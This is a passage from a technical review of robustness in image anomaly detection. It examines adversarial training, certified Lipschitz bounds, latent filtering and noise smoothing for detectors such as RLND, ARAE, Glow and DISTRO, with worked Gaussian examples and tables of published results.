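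The weight of 0.001 does not guarantee a small influence either. If the measured distances of the closest outliers fell by 0.1 while those of the inliers stayed the same, the ratio would rise by a factor of about 10^14 and dominate every other loss, while a rise of 0.1 would shrink the ratio by a similar factor and leave it with almost no gradient. The smaller exponent that the released GPND code may use would reduce these swings. The actual implementation probably does something similar or works with logarithms, since training on the formula as printed would be very unstable.

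The code could settle these questions, but it doesn't seem to be public. West Virginia University's computer vision laboratory lists code for GPND but not for RLND. *Novelty anomaly detection*, the laboratory's page on the topic by Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues, links to code for GPND but not for GPNDI. The 2023 paper doesn't link to any code.

### Why distance alone cannot satisfy the objective

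Even with a corrected exponential distribution, an attacker can equalise the distances of an inlier and an outlier that differ by less than 2ε, or reverse their order, just as an attacker can turn a 3 and a 7 within 2ε of each other into the same image. So no threshold on distance protects an inlier and an outlier that both lie within ε of the boundary.

With the MNIST settings, 2ε is 4.8, the full width of the accepted region. Almost all of the synthetic outliers in the rate-5 reading start within 1 of the boundary, so an attacker can bring those inside. The objective would be achievable only if training left an empty band around the boundary, drawing inliers only from distances below ν0 − ε and outliers only from distances above ν0 + ε. On MNIST, inliers would start below 2.4 and outliers above 7.2, and after the perturbation the two groups would meet at 4.8 without overlapping. This would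 mean giving up on protecting images inside the band, which an attacker with this budget can always push across the boundary.

A network has a better chance of separating real outliers from inliers, because it can use direction as well as distance. A 7 with exaggerated noise and an 8 may lie equally far from the manifold of 7s, but in different directions. A score that treats some directions as more anomalous than others could separate them. The network does not learn this from the synthetic outliers, since they lie on the same lines as the synthetic inliers. Where the two synthetic groups overlap in distance, the same image can occur as an inlier in one batch and an outlier in another, so no score can separate them there.

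With a rate of 5, perturbed outliers are more common than perturbed inliers between distances of 2.4 and about 3.0, and less common beyond that. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule that best separates the two groups is then the wrong one, because it calls an image an outlier if it lies close to the manifold. This rule would catch 96% of the synthetic outliers and accept 87% of the synthetic inliers. An encoder could approximate it by projecting nearby images badly, which would raise their measured distance. The isometry and pseudo-inverse penalties discourage this, as does the reconstruction loss, which covers perturbed inliers at the same distances.

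The decoder may also change the manifold. The perturbed inliers contain enlarged versions of the errors that GPNDI makes on its training images. If many training images share an error, such as a stroke ending that the decoder always blurs, the reconstruction loss now pushes the network harder to correct it. The manifold would then pass closer to genuine inliers, and their likelihoods would rise. This could improve detection even if L_r contributed nothing, though the 16 latent variables limit how much additional variation the decoder can represent.

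Almohsen and colleagues expect the robust prior to counteract autoencoders' tendency to reconstruct some outliers well, by penalising the likelihood of outliers. Almohsen's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Representations for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2023), describes the related aim of favouring models that can represent only inliers well. Minimising L_r would serve that aim if the synthetic outliers lay outside the inliers after perturbation. With the printed settings, however, it would mainly penalise good reconstructions of images about halfway between the manifold and the boundary, and the detector is supposed to accept those images.

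RLND nevertheless scores higher than GPNDI on both clean and perturbed images in the published experiments. Either the code used different settings from those in the paper, or much of the gain comes from the extra epochs and the perturbed inliers.

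## What robustness costs on clean data

Training a density model to withstand perturbations usually makes it fit clean data worse. Pope and colleagues calculated this loss of fit for a spherical Gaussian and measured it on the flow model Glow. RLND seems to avoid it, since Almohsen and colleagues report better detection than GPNDI even without an attack. Comparing the two results requires separating a model's fit to the data from its ability to detect outliers.

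### Adversarial training of a spherical Gaussian

Suppose the inliers have n coordinates, each with variance σ², and a Gaussian model has learned this distribution. The worst perturbation moves an inlier from distance r to distance r + ε from the mean. Adversarial training then fits a new Gaussian to the perturbed samples. These still lie evenly around the old mean, so the mean stays where it was. The new variance is the average squared distance divided by n:

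E( (r + ε)² ) / n = σ²(1 + α), where α = (2ε·E(r) + ε²) / (nσ²)

The wider Gaussian gives clean inliers a lower log-likelihood on average, by

(n/2) · ( log(1 + α) − α/(1 + α) )

In return, the average drop under attack shrinks from nα/2 to nα/(2(1 + α)), because the same push outwards now covers fewer standard deviations.

With 10 dimensions, σ = 1 and ε = 1, the average distance E(r) is 3.08 and α is about 0.72. The table gives the results in nats. The hybrid row assumes that half of the training samples are clean, which halves α.

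| Training | Variance | Loss on clean inliers | Further drop under attack | Total loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Hybrid | 1.36 | 0.21 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| Adversarial | 1.72 | 0.61 | 2.09 | 2.70 |

Hybrid training achieves about five sixths of the improvement under attack for about a third of the clean cost.

If each round of training perturbs the original samples, only the first round changes the model. After that round the model is still a spherical Gaussian with the same mean, so the worst perturbation of each sample is the same as before, and later rounds fit the same perturbed samples. The claim by Pope and colleagues that m rounds multiply the variance by (1 + α)^m therefore does not hold in this case.

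The variance keeps growing only if each round perturbs the samples that the previous round already moved. After m rounds they have moved by mε, which exceeds the attacker's limit. Even then, the growth slows if ε stays fixed. In the example, two rounds give a variance of 2.63, whereas (1 + α)² would be 2.95.

### A steadier score with the same decisions

The likelihood under a spherical Gaussian depends only on the distance from the mean, and falls as that distance grows. The standard and adversarially trained models therefore rank all inputs in the same order, so adversarial training leaves AUROC unchanged on both clean and attacked inputs, whatever the outliers are.

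In the 10-dimensional example, adversarial training doesn't change which points are accepted if the threshold is reset to accept 95% of clean inliers. The likelihood at the threshold changes, but both models accept everything within 4.28 of the mean. An attacker with ε = 1 can therefore get any inlier more than 3.28 from the mean rejected. That is 38% of inliers under either model, even though adversarial training shrinks the average drop in log-likelihood by more than 40%.

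The calculation also provides little information about images, because adversarial training's harm to clean data and its protection against attack both stay small in high dimensions. With 3,072 coordinates, σ = 1 and ε = 1, adversarial training lowers the log-likelihood of clean inliers by 0.97 nats and reduces the drop under attack from 55.9 to 54.0 nats.

Adversarial training matters more when the variances differ. Take the earlier Gaussian with 3,072 directions, one of which has a variance of only 0.0001, and let ε be 0.3. The worst perturbation pushes almost every inlier along the narrow direction, and a model fitted to the perturbed samples has a variance of about 0.095 there. A push of 0.3 along that direction lowers the log-likelihood by 474 nats on average under the original model and by 0.5 under the new one. The new model also lowers the average log-likelihood of clean inliers by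 2.9 nats. Against this model, an attacker would do better to push inliers outwards along the other directions, which lowers their log-likelihood by about 17 nats and leaves most of them accepted.

(Another full round of fitting would undo this. The attack would now use the other directions, so the narrow one would shrink back to its original variance. Training has to change the model gradually to settle between the two.)

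In this case the ranking does change, and the detector loses the ability to catch some outliers. An outlier that differs from the inliers only by 0.2 along the narrow direction is 20 standard deviations away. The original model scores it 200 nats below a typical inlier, far beyond the threshold of 64. The retrained model scores it 0.2 nats below and accepts it. The detector now misses all outliers of this kind, yet its average likelihood on clean data falls by only 2.9 nats, so that average is a poor measure of how much detection ability the robust model loses.

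### One perturbation for every input

Pope and colleagues also found that retraining does not help against an attacker who adds the same perturbation δ to every input. If every training sample moves by δ, the fitted mean moves by δ and the covariance stays the same, so the new model is as sensitive as the old one.

Retraining on samples that all share one shift makes a detector worse if its real inliers have not moved. For a Gaussian with σ = 1, a shared shift of length 1 lowers the average log-likelihood of inliers by 0.5 nats before retraining. After retraining on the shifted samples, clean inliers already score 0.5 nats lower on average. An attacker who then shifts them by 1 in the opposite direction puts their mean 2 away from the model's mean, which lowers the average by 2 nats in total. Training on shifts in both directions would avoid this, since it widens the Gaussian along that axis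 instead of moving it.

### Glow with and without adversarial training

Pope and colleagues trained Glow on images perturbed by 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels. They compared this with ordinary training and with hybrid training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. The table gives the NLL on CIFAR-10 in bits per dimension.

| Training | Clean | Attacked, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
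| Ordinary | 3.4 | about 2 million (unstable) |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Purely adversarial training raises the clean NLL by 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 4,000 bits per image. Hybrid training raises it by 0.2, or about 600 bits per image, and does almost as well under attack, so it is clearly the better choice for anyone who wants good likelihoods. The Gaussian example shows the same pattern, but less strongly.

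Adversarial training isn't clearly the better choice for a detector. The attack adds 2.3 bits per dimension to the hybrid model's average score but only 1.1 to that of the adversarially trained model. Whether an attacked image still passes depends on how these increases compare with the ordinary variation among inliers, which is large. The frog photograph that Pope and colleagues attacked scored 1.6 under Glow, when the average was 3.4. If adversarial training left the variation about as large, many attacked images would stay within the normal range after an increase of 1.1, and fewer would after an increase of 2.3.

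They also trained Glow in all three ways on LSUN scenes, where the ordinary model was much less fragile. For both datasets the paper reports only the NLL, not AUROC or any other measure of detection accuracy.

The NLL under attack can improve enormously without any effect on detection. Take the ordinary Glow and average its density with a uniform one:

p′(x) = ½ p(x) + ½ c

The clean NLL rises by at most 1 bit per image, or 0.0003 bits per dimension. The attacked NLL can't exceed 8.0003 bits per dimension, because the uniform half of p′ alone guarantees that much density. The attacked NLL therefore falls from 2 million to about 8 without retraining. But p′ rises whenever p rises, so the two densities rank every pair of images alike (as long as the computer keeps enough digits), and an attacker succeeds against one exactly when the same perturbation succeeds against the other. Adversarial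 training does change the ranking, so its improvement may well be more useful than this one, though you can't tell from the NLL alone.

### RLND on unperturbed images

Almohsen and colleagues measure anomaly detection on clean images, with one digit or type of clothing at a time as the inlier class. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Share of outliers | MNIST, GPNDI | MNIST, RLND | Fashion-MNIST, GPNDI | Fashion-MNIST, RLND |
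|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.986 |
| 20% | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| 30% | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| 40% | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.904 | 0.961 |
| 50% | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.873 | 0.954 |

RLND is ahead in every row, and its lead grows with the share of outliers. With 50% outliers, its lead in F1 is 0.021 on MNIST and 0.081 on Fashion-MNIST. Almohsen and colleagues conclude that the prior is a useful regularizer even without attacks.

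The gain on Fashion-MNIST is probably much smaller than that. In their attack experiments, Almohsen and colleagues include results for a perturbation of size zero, again with 50% outliers. RLND's F1 scores are the same as above, but GPNDI now scores 0.961 on MNIST and 0.937 on Fashion-MNIST, so RLND improves on it by 0.013 and 0.017. AUROC rises from 0.990 to 0.993 on MNIST and from 0.979 to 0.987 on Fashion-MNIST.

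The paper doesn't explain the two sets of GPNDI scores. The lower scores on MNIST are identical to those published in 2022, so they seem to be copied. The higher ones seem to come from models that Almohsen and colleagues retrained for the new experiments. If so, the higher ones are the fairer comparison. A gain of 0.013 to 0.017 is still an improvement, but the paper gives only averages and doesn't report how much the scores vary between data splits.

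The precision and recall at zero perturbation show where the gain comes from. For a test set of 1,000 inliers and 1,000 outliers, they imply approximately these numbers of accepted images:

| | Inliers accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GPNDI | 951 | 28 |
| MNIST, RLND | 977 | 29 |
| Fashion-MNIST, GPNDI | 931 | 60 |
| Fashion-MNIST, RLND | 956 | 46 |

On MNIST, RLND accepts more inliers and the same number of outliers, as expected if the extra training mainly improved the reconstruction of inliers. On Fashion-MNIST, it also rejects more outliers. These results are weak evidence about the cause because each model has its own threshold, and a better ranking can raise either recall or precision, depending on the threshold.

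On Coil-100, Almohsen and colleagues also compare RLND with R-graph, which uses image features from VGG, a large pretrained network. Each cell shows AUROC followed by F1.

| Inlier categories | Share of outliers | GPNDI | RLND | R-graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.984 / 0.894 | 0.990 / 0.989 | 0.997 / 0.990 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.960 / 0.953 | 0.980 / 0.970 | 0.996 / 0.970 |
| 7 | 15% | 0.950 / 0.964 | 0.985 / 0.981 | 0.996 / 0.955 |

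RLND beats GPNDI throughout. The largest gain in F1, from 0.894 to 0.989, is due in large part to GPNDI's unusually poor result in that test, which was well below GPND's.

R-graph has the higher AUROC in all three tests. Almohsen and colleagues stress that RLND matches or surpasses R-graph's F1 scores (0.989 against 0.990 in the first test) with a small autoencoder trained from scratch on about 70 images per category. That is impressive for so little data, but the F1 scores may not be comparable. With inliers as the positive class and 15% outliers, accepting every image already gives an F1 of 0.919. The same comparison lists 0.342 for OutRank, an older method, which makes sense only if outliers are the positive class for that score. If the same is true of R-graph's score, its 0.955 is harder to achieve than RLND's result. AUROC doesn't depend on this choice, so it is the better measure here.

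### What could explain the gain

The gain could come from the robust prior, the 30 extra epochs or the perturbed inliers in the other losses. Almohsen and colleagues report no ablation that separates them.

The 30 extra epochs at a new learning rate could easily account for RLND's remaining F1 lead of 0.017 on Fashion-MNIST. Between the two sets of GPNDI results on that dataset, F1 rises from 0.873 to 0.937, a difference nearly four times as large as that lead. The robust prior has nothing to do with this rise, so some difference in training or data splits must have caused it.

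The perturbed inliers could also explain the higher recall on MNIST, because they push the autoencoder to reconstruct details it had missed.

The case for the prior is weaker because of the problem with its printed settings. If the code used better settings, the prior could help because it supplies outliers to train on, even without an attacker. Running RLND with ε = 0 would test this, since it keeps the synthetic inliers and outliers but removes the worst-case perturbation. If the gain on clean data remained, robustness would not be its cause.

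### ARAE, where robust training also helped

*ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) provides an earlier, better-controlled test of whether robust training can improve anomaly detection on clean data. It starts from the observation that autoencoders generalise too well. An ordinary denoising autoencoder trained only on 8s also reconstructs a 1 almost perfectly, so the reconstruction error is too small to identify the 1 as an anomaly. Their adversarially trained autoencoder turns the 1 into something like an 8, which leaves a large error.

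The method, ARAE, attacks the encoder. For each training image x, PGD looks for the perturbation that changes the latent vector most:

maximise ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖² with every pixel changed by at most ε

Writing x* for the perturbed image, training then minimises

‖x − f(g(x*))‖² + 0.1 · ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

The reconstruction term trains the autoencoder to recover the clean image from the perturbed one, whereas RLND's algorithm, read literally, does not. The other term keeps the latent vectors of x and x* close. An encoder could minimise this term by mapping all images to nearly the same point, but the decoder could not then reproduce the differences between 8s, and the reconstruction term would rise. According to Salehi and colleagues, balancing the two terms produces a compact latent space in which outliers also land near the inliers, so the decoder tends to produce a normal image for any input.

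ARAE has no density and uses the reconstruction error alone as its anomaly score. For MNIST the encoder has three fully connected layers, and ε is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Salehi and colleagues trained the same network in several ways and measured clean AUROC on MNIST:

| Training | One digit as inliers | Two digits as inliers |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (denoising autoencoder) | 0.959 | 0.928 |
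| Attack on the reconstruction error | 0.964 | – |
| Attack on the latent vector (ARAE) | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| ARAE with several kinds of attack | 0.975 | 0.954 |

ARAE does better than the denoising autoencoder on nine of the ten digits and ties on the 1. On 8s, the hardest digit, AUROC rises from 0.891 to 0.924, and to 0.956 when the attacks also include Euclidean perturbations, rotations and shifts. So the gain isn't due only to a better network. But the random noise only went up to 0.1, while the attack went up to 0.2, so denoising with stronger noise might have closed part of the gap.

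An attack on the reconstruction error achieves much less than an attack on the latent vector. Salehi and colleagues explain that the decoder can compensate for a disturbed latent vector, so the network can resist an attack on the reconstruction error without learning a stable latent code. The robust prior works on a score that consists mostly of reconstruction error. ARAE's success therefore supports the robust prior only indirectly, and is better evidence for using perturbed inliers in training.

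How ARAE compares with other methods depends on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, its AUROC of 0.936 beats the best competitor's 0.928. On Coil-100, it reaches 0.998, 0.997 and 0.993 with one, four and seven inlier categories, higher than RLND each time, though with different data splits. On MNIST, its F1 scores are slightly below GPND's. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC is 0.717, behind two methods at 0.733 and 0.731, and that average excludes the five classes on which ARAE scored below 0.6.

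Salehi and colleagues tested attacks on only one digit, the 8, and perturbed only inliers. Under PGD attacks on the reconstruction error, ARAE's AUROC was 0.86 at ε = 0.05 and 0.76 at ε = 0.1. The AUROC of LSA, a competing autoencoder, fell to 0.56 and 0.17 at the same two values.

### Newer detectors usually pay

Later work mostly finds that robustness lowers performance on clean data. The most useful comparison is in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025). Their detector, COBRA, distorts normal images to create pseudo-anomalies and learns features that separate the two groups, while PGD perturbs both during training. When they replaced adversarial training with clean training and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged, average clean AUROC rose from 0.841 to 0.907, and robustness fell.

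Training on pseudo-anomalies improved clean detection a great deal, while perturbing them hurt it. On four datasets, COBRA's average clean AUROC was 0.878 with pseudo-anomalies and 0.728 in a version adapted to train without them. On MVTec AD, a benchmark of factory products, the scores were 0.891 and 0.576. RLND introduces pseudo-anomalies and perturbations together, so a gain on clean data does not prove that robustness leaves clean detection unharmed.

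Synthetic outliers only help if they are realistic enough. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) used a text-guided image generator to turn inliers into related but different objects. A detector trained adversarially on these outliers had a clean AUROC of 0.994 on MNIST, compared with 0.601 when the outliers were Gaussian noise. The averages over six datasets were 0.851 and 0.548. They also report that RODEO performs worse on clean data than the best ordinary detectors, and that its clean performance improves with standard instead of adversarial training.

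Papers describe this cost in similar ways. *FrameShield* (2025), which detects anomalies in video, also loses clean accuracy and describes the trade-off as intrinsic to robust optimisation. Training it with TRADES, a loss function designed to balance clean and robust performance, gave slightly better clean accuracy but less robustness.

Losses of this size on clean data may not be intrinsic to robustness. The defence in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* keeps clean AUROC within 0.002, 0.020 and 0.031 of the undefended detector's on three datasets. It is worse at locating the anomaly within the image. In the worst case, on photographs of metal parts, the localisation score falls from 0.905 to 0.844.

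Comparisons between unrelated detectors exaggerate how much robustness lowers performance on clean data. *PatchGuard* has a clean AUROC of 0.881 on MVTec AD, where most ordinary detectors score about 0.99. But these detectors also differ in their networks and training data, so robustness may not explain the whole gap.

Robust training harms clean-data performance least on digits and clothing, and the Gaussian with one narrow direction suggests why. Robust training makes a detector ignore small deviations in directions where inliers hardly vary. A 3 differs from a 7 by whole strokes, so a detector trained on 7s can ignore these deviations and still reject the 3. It may even improve if the deviations were mostly noise. But a hairline scratch on a metal part consists almost entirely of such deviations, so a robustly trained detector is more likely to miss it. All of RLND's published tests use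 whole objects of the wrong category as outliers, the kind that robust training is least likely to make a detector miss.

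## Smoothness constraints, latent filtering and certified bounds

Adversarial training and the robust prior both aim to make a detector stable, but neither proves that any particular input is safe. Another approach limits how fast the score can change with the input. If the limit is known, it yields a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a score or decision by more than a stated amount.

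### Lipschitz margins

A score s has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes s by more than L × d. Let s be higher for more normal inputs, as the log-likelihood is, and let τ be its threshold. For every perturbation of length at most ε,

s(x) − Lε ≤ s(x + δ) ≤ s(x) + Lε

An inlier with s(x) ≥ τ + Lε therefore stays accepted, and an outlier with s(x) < τ − Lε stays rejected. If L is 2 and an inlier scores 3 above the threshold, no perturbation of length 1.5 or less can make the detector reject it. Checking this requires evaluating the score once, without running an attack.

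The same reasoning gives a lower bound on AUROC under attack. At worst, an attack lowers every inlier's score by Lε and raises every outlier's by Lε, so the AUROC is at least the probability that a random inlier's clean score exceeds a random outlier's by more than 2Lε. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) derives this bound for networks with L = 1, which score inputs by signed distance to the boundary of the normal region rather than by density.

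A small L means little by itself, because dividing a score by 10 divides both L and every margin by 10. The useful measure is the margin relative to L.

A log-density usually has no global Lipschitz constant. For a spherical Gaussian with variance σ², the slope of the log-density at distance r from the mean is r/σ², which grows without limit, so no single L holds everywhere. A bound can still hold locally, because within ε of a point x at distance r, the slope is at most (r + ε)/σ². In the earlier example with 3,072 directions of variance 1, a typical inlier lies 55.4 from the mean. For ε = 0.3, the local bound allows a drop of 16.71 nats, and the true worst case is 16.67 nats.

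Clipping the score also limits its slope, to at most 57 if the detector gives every point more than 57 from the mean the same log-likelihood as a point at 57. No decision changes, because the threshold lies at about 56.6. Another option is to replace the log-density with the distance from the mean, which ranks all inputs the same way and has L = 1. With that score, 89% of inliers are certifiably safe at ε = 0.3.

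None of these methods makes a sharp density robust. If one direction has a variance of 0.0001, the score (distance measured in standard deviations) has a Lipschitz constant of L = 100. To be certified, an inlier would have to score at least 30 below the threshold, and almost none do. The certificate fails because the attack actually works, so the model itself has to change.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a neural network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but this bound is often far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if no input triggers the worst case in all ten at once.

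### A certified autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each image as a distribution over latent vectors, with mean μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x). The decoder reconstructs the image from a latent vector sampled from that distribution. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. This bound combines reconstruction quality with a penalty for latent distributions far from a standard normal.

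Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, constrain the decoder, the encoder's mean and the encoder's standard deviation to have Lipschitz constants a, b and c respectively. They make each layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so that it can't magnify differences, and use an activation function that only sorts values within small groups. They then multiply by a fixed factor in each layer to set the overall constant to any chosen value.

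A perturbation δ moves the latent mean by at most b‖δ‖ and the standard deviations by at most c‖δ‖, and the decoder magnifies the result by at most a. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the reconstruction moves by more than r is at most

a² ( b²‖δ‖² + (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)² ) / r²

A second bound, based on the chi-squared distribution, is tighter in some cases. If σ is a constant chosen in advance, the guarantee no longer depends on the input. The reconstruction then moves by at most r with probability at least q whenever ‖δ‖ is below

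√( (1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

Barrett and colleagues use r = 8 and q = 0.5 in their MNIST experiments. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.22 if a and b are both 5, and 0.05 if they are both 10. These are small perturbations, whereas a change of 8 is equivalent to switching 64 pixels between black and white.

The guarantee covers the reconstruction but not the likelihood bound. It can be extended to the reconstruction error, which changes by at most r + ‖δ‖, but that limit is 8.2 here, while RLND's whole accepted region on MNIST is only about 4.8 wide. The rest of the likelihood bound contains log σ(x), which falls without limit as σ(x) approaches zero, so the three constants don't control it.

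In practice, the constrained VAEs are more robust than their bounds guarantee. When Barrett and colleagues attacked them, the safe radii were larger on average than those of a standard VAE at every constant they tried. However, the log-likelihood of the reconstructions falls as robustness rises. They put the useful range of constants at about 5 to 10, since lower values spoil the reconstructions and higher ones give no more robustness than a standard VAE. The constraint also scatters the latent vectors well beyond the standard normal distribution, which would affect any detector that scores latent position. A heavier penalty on the latent distribution reduced the scatter.

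### A smoother flow for contaminated training data

RobustRealNVP, the flow by Liu and colleagues that discards low-density training points, does have a density as its score. It also limits the Lipschitz constants of the networks inside its coupling layers. But the theory behind it needs smoothness in a different variable. It assumes that the density at any fixed input changes slowly with the model's parameters θ:

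|p_θ₁(x) − p_θ₂(x)| ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

The gradient of −log p_θ(x) with respect to θ then has length at most L/p_θ(x). After the method discards the lowest-density points, no remaining anomaly can change the parameters much in one step.

A density that is smooth in θ need not be smooth in x. Suppose one density on the interval from 0 to 1 alternates between 0 and 2 in thin strips, a second density has the strips swapped, and θ is the weight of the first in a mixture of the two. Changing θ by 0.01 changes the mixture density by at most 0.02 at any x. But when θ is 1, an arbitrarily small step across the edge of a strip can take an input from density 2 to density 0.

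The constraint on the coupling layers does limit how fast the flow's output changes with x, provided the inputs are bounded. Liu and colleagues show that a layer's constant is at most about

e + B·e·L_s + L_t

where B is the largest input length, and L_s and L_t are the constants of the layer's scaling and shifting networks. With B = 10 and both constants equal to 1, this is 31. Four such layers give a bound of about 900,000, too large to certify anything. The log-density also contains the squared length of the latent vector, which has no global constant.

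The experiments test the problem the theory was meant to address. On 16 benchmark datasets, RobustRealNVP had an average rank of 2.9 among nine methods, compared with 4.4 for an ordinary RealNVP and 3.1 for isolation forest, a classical tree-based method. With 10% anomalies in the CIFAR-10 training data, it was best in 15 of 20 tests. All of these experiments used unperturbed test inputs. On CIFAR-10, the flow models features from a pretrained network that has no smoothness constraint, so an attacker could exploit that network even if the flow were smooth.

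### Filtering the latent code

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, remove information instead of constraining the networks. Their module, PrincipaLS (short for Principal Latent Space), sits between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder turns a 32 × 32 image into a 4 × 4 grid with many values in each cell. The module compresses this grid by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most:

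1. In each cell it keeps only the position along one learned direction, which leaves one number per cell.
2. It approximates the resulting 16 numbers by a mean grid plus a weighted sum of 8 learned grids.

The filter then reverses both steps and passes the result to the decoder. Because the learned directions stay fixed at test time, an attacker can influence the reconstruction only through 8 numbers. This much compression suits a detector that only has to reproduce one class, but the same filter cut the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier from 83.3% to 36.0%.

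Lo and colleagues combine the filter with adversarial training on inliers. Their two-sided PGD attack targets the reconstruction error within a maximum-norm budget. The table gives AUROC for a plain autoencoder.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean, no defence | PGD, no defence | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, filter added | Clean, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 | 0.973 |
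| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| MVTec AD | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 | 0.638 |
| ShanghaiTech (video) | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.223 | 0.498 |

The filter helps on every dataset, but on the last three, attacked outliers still usually score as more normal than attacked inliers. The undefended autoencoder was also close to chance on CIFAR-10 and ShanghaiTech before any attack. The meaningful results are therefore those on digits and clothing, where the filter also slightly improves clean AUROC. The filter slows the autoencoder by 13.3%.

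PGD is one of eight attacks in the study. Four others also use the defended model's gradients, and one of these four alters only the border pixels. Another attack transfers perturbations from an undefended GPND. The filter gave the best AUROC in most of these tests. The exceptions include MVTec AD under the transfer attack, where the filter scored 0.542 and the undefended model scored 0.595.

The remaining two attacks target the filter explicitly. One adds a term that makes the latent code similar before and after filtering, so that the filter has nothing to remove. The other pushes the filtered code away from its clean value. Both were weaker than plain PGD, and increasing the weight of the added term weakened them further. This is limited evidence of robustness, because plain PGD already computes gradients through the filter and targets the actual score, and an extra objective can easily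 make that optimisation less effective.

Lo and colleagues also added the filter to seven detectors. For every detector, it beat the six other defences they tried on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For GPND on MNIST, PGD lowered AUROC from 0.946 to 0.128. Adversarial training raised it to 0.582, and the filter raised it to 0.741. The attack and the benchmark's novelty score both use reconstruction error, so this result is weak evidence about GPND's likelihood.

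Lo and colleagues tested the two attack directions separately and found a weakness of training on inliers alone. When PGD perturbed only the outliers on MNIST, both defences lowered the autoencoder's AUROC, from 0.939 with no defence to 0.753 with adversarial training and 0.881 with the filter. They attribute this to overfitting on perturbed inliers.

PrincipaLS has no certified bound on the anomaly score. Its filtered latent code changed about a thousand times less under attack than the codes of other defended models, but a decoder can magnify small differences, so a small change in the code doesn't guarantee a small change in the score.

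### Averaging over random noise

A detector can also smooth its score without constraining any layer, by averaging the score over many noisy copies of the input. If the original score always lies between 0 and 1, its average under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply this to the confidence of an image classifier, meaning the probability p of its most likely class. If the smoothed p exceeds ½, they prove that the confidence stays below

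p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p) for ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.12 and p = 0.6, the Euclidean radius is 0.03 and the bound is 0.80. Once p is above about 0.66, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore empty. For p at or below ½, where a good detector would put most outliers, the theorem gives no radius.

The "guaranteed" Euclidean AUROC of 0.890 reported for CIFAR-10 doesn't measure a worst case. The evaluation applies the upper bound to both inliers and outliers, and because the bound rises with p, the order of any two certified images stays the same. It also gives uncertified images a score of zero, which makes them look like outliers without proving that they are. Each image needs 10,000 noisy copies, and the result still has a failure probability of 0.001.

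The full system, DISTRO, adds a diffusion model that removes noise before classification and a separate network that learns to tell inliers from known outliers. Tracking the range of possible values through each layer of that network gives a certified bound in the maximum norm. DISTRO's clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.987. If an attacker may change each pixel of an outlier by up to 0.01, the guaranteed AUROC is 0.595 and the AUROC under the attacks tested is 0.832, so the true worst case lies between the two. On CIFAR-100 the guaranteed AUROC falls to 0.375, which is worse than chance. DISTRO needs examples of outliers for training, and its score is not a density.

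Percentiles of the anomaly score under Gaussian noise can certify a log-likelihood, but averages can't, because the proof for averages requires a bounded score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that shifting Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ by ε can raise the probability of an event from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If ε = σ, an event of probability 50% can rise to at most 84%, so the median score of the perturbed input can't exceed the 84th percentile of the scores around the original input. If that percentile is below the alarm level, no perturbation of length σ can trigger an alarm.

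*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses percentile smoothing because anomaly scores for time series are typically unbounded and may vary widely. It derives a certificate against a fixed threshold for perturbations measured by dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for stretching and delays in time. The argument doesn't require a Lipschitz constant and would apply equally to a negative log-likelihood.

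For images, certification requires too much noise. Certifying RLND's MNIST budget of 2.4 with the 98th percentile would require noise with a standard deviation σ of about 1.2 in every pixel, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Even much weaker noise hides the fine regularities that dominate an image density, as Li and Kluger showed with random changes of one grey level.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses the median without a certificate. Its method, ROSS, takes the median of a classifier-based score over 25 noisy copies of the input. If the median is high enough, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the copies agree more closely. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, with PGD changing each colour value by up to 8/255.

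| Noise σ | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
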